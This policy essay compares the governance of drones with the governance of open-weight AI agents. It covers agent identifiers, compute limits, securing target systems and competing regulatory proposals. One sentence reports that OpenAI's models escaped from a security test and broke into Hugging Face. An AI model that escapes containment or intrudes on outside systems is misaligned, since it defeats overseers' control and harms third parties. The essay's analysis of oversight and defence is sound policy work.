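So far, even companies that sell agents rarely make them identifiable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven had published the fixed labels and network addresses that a website would need to recognise them. Six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

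*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect agents that browse the web, concludes that voluntary identification is ineffective because some agents don't take part. A missing identifier also means very little while so many harmless agents lack one. Stadium guards face the same problem with drones that don't broadcast identification.

It is also less obvious what an agent identifier should identify. A drone's serial number belongs to one aircraft, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a model's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its files, is the same for everyone who runs that release. According to *AI Identity* (2026), one agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. Agents can also pass tasks to other agents, and no standard is yet in use for verifying the chain of delegation back to the person who authorised it.

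In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to number plates. The name could be visible only to authorised parties, much as only officials can match a drone's serial number to its owner. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

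Identifiers could still work better for agents than for drones. A drone that broadcasts no identifier can fly over a prison without the prison's cooperation, but an agent has to connect to the service it wants to use, and the service can refuse the connection.

Chan and colleagues note that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first company to adopt one gains little, which makes adoption hard to start. Tools that let a person stop or undo an agent's actions don't have this problem, because they help even the first company that installs them.

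### Parts controls and limits on computing

The case for limiting computing is weaker than the case for limiting drone parts if the following argument holds:

1. Supply controls put the most pressure on people who use up equipment and have to replace it.
2. An agent uses up neither its weights nor the chips it runs on.
3. So supply controls put less pressure on people who run agents than on armed groups that lose drones every week.

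The claim about chips is true for someone who owns them. Someone who rents a server has to keep paying, and the cloud company can end the contract. Limits on computing restrict how many agents a person can run, and how large a model they can use, more than whether they can run an agent. Ten thousand agents need something like a data centre, while one agent with a small model needs only a laptop. About 41 percent of the modified models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or home graphics card. Models of that size are much weaker than a model such as Kimi K3.

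Computing limits may do more to control who trains new models. Kembery explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) that regulators have relied on them because few companies can afford the largest training runs, the data centres are hard to hide, and the amount of computing gives an early indication of what a model will be able to do. He warns that smaller models and training spread across many sites could escape these limits.

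Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. The share still needed after two years would be:

1 ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 14 percent

The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5.3 to 13 months would leave between 4 and 28 percent. Kembery accepts that progress could level off. But even at the slow end of that range, a limit that prevents a company from training a certain model today might not prevent it in two years. Drone parts got cheaper too, but someone who wanted 100 drones still had to obtain 400 motors.

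### Counter-drone defence and system security

A net stops a drone no matter who built it or what software it runs. Similarly, an agent has to act on a system, such as a bank account or a company's network, to do harm. Securing those systems should therefore protect them from any agent, whether its model is open or closed, even if someone has removed its refusals.

Defending targets works better in some ways against agents than against drones. A jammer protects only one stadium, but a software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer, although each customer still has to install it. Companies also have more legal freedom to defend themselves. An American stadium owner may not jam a drone, and the police need federal training before they can, whereas a company can block an agent from its own servers without permission.

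Companies can also reverse some of the harm, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback. A company that keeps good backups can restore records an agent deleted, whereas no one can undo an injury from a falling drone. But a rollback can't undo data theft, because the thief still has the data.

Security at the target fails when an agent only gives advice, because someone who asks it to help plan a physical attack may never touch a computer system that a security team monitors. Other defences may apply, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, but each kind of harm needs its own defence.

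Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. For example, a power company that gives an agent access to its control systems now has to protect the agent too.

### Cronin and Kreps on drones and AI

Others compared drones and AI before capable open-weight agents existed. In *Power to the People*, Cronin (2020) treats both as part of a long history of ordinary people gaining access to lethal technology. She argues that states are trying and failing to stop this.

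*Roundtable XII-14*, by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), contains three reviews of Cronin's book and her reply. The reviews describe her distinction between closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments or scientific elites keep to themselves, and open ones, which the public can buy, use and adapt. Dynamite was an open technology that Alfred Nobel tried to control with patents and his own factories, but competitors produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to regulate it because the mining and railway industries wanted it.

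Open-weight models fit neither category neatly, because anyone can use one but few can make one. Another of Cronin's examples, the AK-47 rifle, may be a closer match. The Soviet Union kept the rifle secret at first, then supplied it to allies for money and influence. Yugoslavia copied it by reverse engineering, much as some AI companies train models on a competitor's answers. A few companies can decide not to publish a model's weights, just as a few leaders could have decided not to export the rifle.

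Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objected that the features attracting terrorists to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. She also thought Cronin relied too much on states, which can themselves use technology to do harm. Cronin replied that the book was about non-state groups, that it did describe abuses by governments, and that she wanted a middle way between repression and neglect. Myanmar's resistance illustrates Avant's concern, because controls that weakened the resistance would have helped an army that bombs villages.

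Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, noticed that makers can now stay involved after a sale. Nobel had no information about the groups that used his dynamite, whereas DJI's drones sent location data back to the company. An AI company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse, but it loses that ability once people run the weights on their own machines. DJI is therefore a better comparison for closed AI models, and ArduPilot for open ones.

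In *Democratizing Harm*, Kreps (2021) looks at how terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers could use AI. She argues that a ban would be impractical because AI has so many civilian uses, and that an international agreement would mostly bind countries that were not the problem. She recommends better defences and forensics, and limits built into commercial drones to keep them out of places such as military bases.

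The drone record gives little evidence that built-in limits would stop the groups Kreps was worried about, since DJI's no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria did not obviously reduce the Islamic State's attacks.

### Differences that could break the comparison

**A drone is a single physical object that someone has to buy.** War on the Rocks reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings in the age of dynamite took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Drones reach users further from the factory, but the Islamic State still depended on parcels and a border town to get them. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and a person in one country can direct an agent at a hospital in another. Police at the World Cup could hope to find a drone pilot near the stadium, but the person behind an agent may live somewhere that won't investigate.

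**Agents can attack many places at once.** Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A pilot who makes one attempt a day should expect to wait nearly three years for a success. Someone who runs 1,000 agents, each making one attempt a day against a different target, should expect one success a day. Controls on drones can be useful even if they miss a few people, because each pilot can attack only so many targets. With agents, one person who gets past the controls may attack many more. But a drone can kill someone directly, while most attacks by agents would result in lost money or data.

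**Agents can supply skill.** The Islamic State's need for trained pilots and workshop staff limited what it could do with cheap drones. Kreps expected AI to make difficult tasks, such as sniping, more routine. If an agent can find a software flaw and write the attack, a criminal no longer has to recruit someone who can. Drones and agents differ partly in degree here, since an autopilot also supplies the skill of keeping a quadcopter balanced, but it can't help its owner plan the rest of the operation.

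**An agent can do harm that nobody chose.** Careless use and deliberate misuse both start with a person's behaviour, but an agent can also follow a reasonable instruction by unreasonable means, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The nearest drone equivalent is an aircraft that flies off after a fault, but its battery soon runs out. Rules for users won't prevent this kind of harm, but limiting the agent's permissions, monitoring it and having a way to stop it might.

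**Few organisations can train a capable model.** Volunteers could write an autopilot in their spare time, but training a leading AI model takes a large company. People who hold a model's weights can retrain it for particular tasks, so Astral Codex Ten slightly overstates the case when it argues that they can't improve on the model and therefore can't become leading developers. Still, a few identifiable companies decide whether to release each new generation, which gives governments an opportunity they never had with hobby autopilots.

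The other differences mostly make agents harder to control than drones, but the small number of developers makes them easier to control before release. Governments couldn't stop people copying autopilots, but they might still be able to limit open-weight models, depending on how many companies would have to agree. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar.

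### Rival policy conclusions

People who accept most of these points still disagree about what to do. Özcan and colleagues would restrict some releases, and propose tiers that let developers publish a model more openly if they can better show that it is safe. They argue that nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and that the lack of catastrophes so far doesn't prove the models are safe.

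Restrictions would also hurt people who use open models for good purposes, and if one country adopted them alone, the only effect might be that its users switch to foreign models. Buytaert adds that rules that only the largest companies can satisfy could protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer.

Buytaert would instead give each party duties that match what it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, and repositories for showing where a model came from and checking its files. Companies that build products would be responsible for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify vehicles, drivers need licences and bars can be liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

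He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence for two claims:

- The model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other existing tools.
- Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move access to another country or website.

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

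His approach fits the drone record in one respect, because people obeyed rules most reliably when someone nearby could enforce them. The duty on users is its weak point. The FAA had trouble finding reckless pilots standing within a few kilometres of their drones, and a user who hides behind an agent could be anywhere. His test for blocking a release may also be nearly impossible to pass. As long as companies in several countries publish strong models, a government will struggle to show that stopping one company would reduce the danger.

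In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. They call it the most neglected defence. Making models behave well would be only one of many protections.

Resilience doesn't require every developer to cooperate, but counter-drone defence shows how slow it can be. Most American police still lacked the training to use their new powers months after Congress granted them. Software companies can move faster, but hospitals and water companies often can't. Resilience also works best against harms that people can survive and repair, so Kapoor and colleagues have a stronger case on fraud than on engineered disease.

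The Astral Codex Ten post argues for waiting until a first, survivable attack persuades governments, because campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and probably fail. It argues that early attacks should be small because AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But it acknowledges that bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

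The Islamic State went from its first drone killing to a sustained bombing campaign in about six months, which is a reason to doubt that a first attack using open-weight agents would leave governments enough time to act. Armies could respond to the drones by destroying workshops and retaking territory. A government that banned open-weight models after an attack would have no workshops to destroy, and the attackers would still have their copies.
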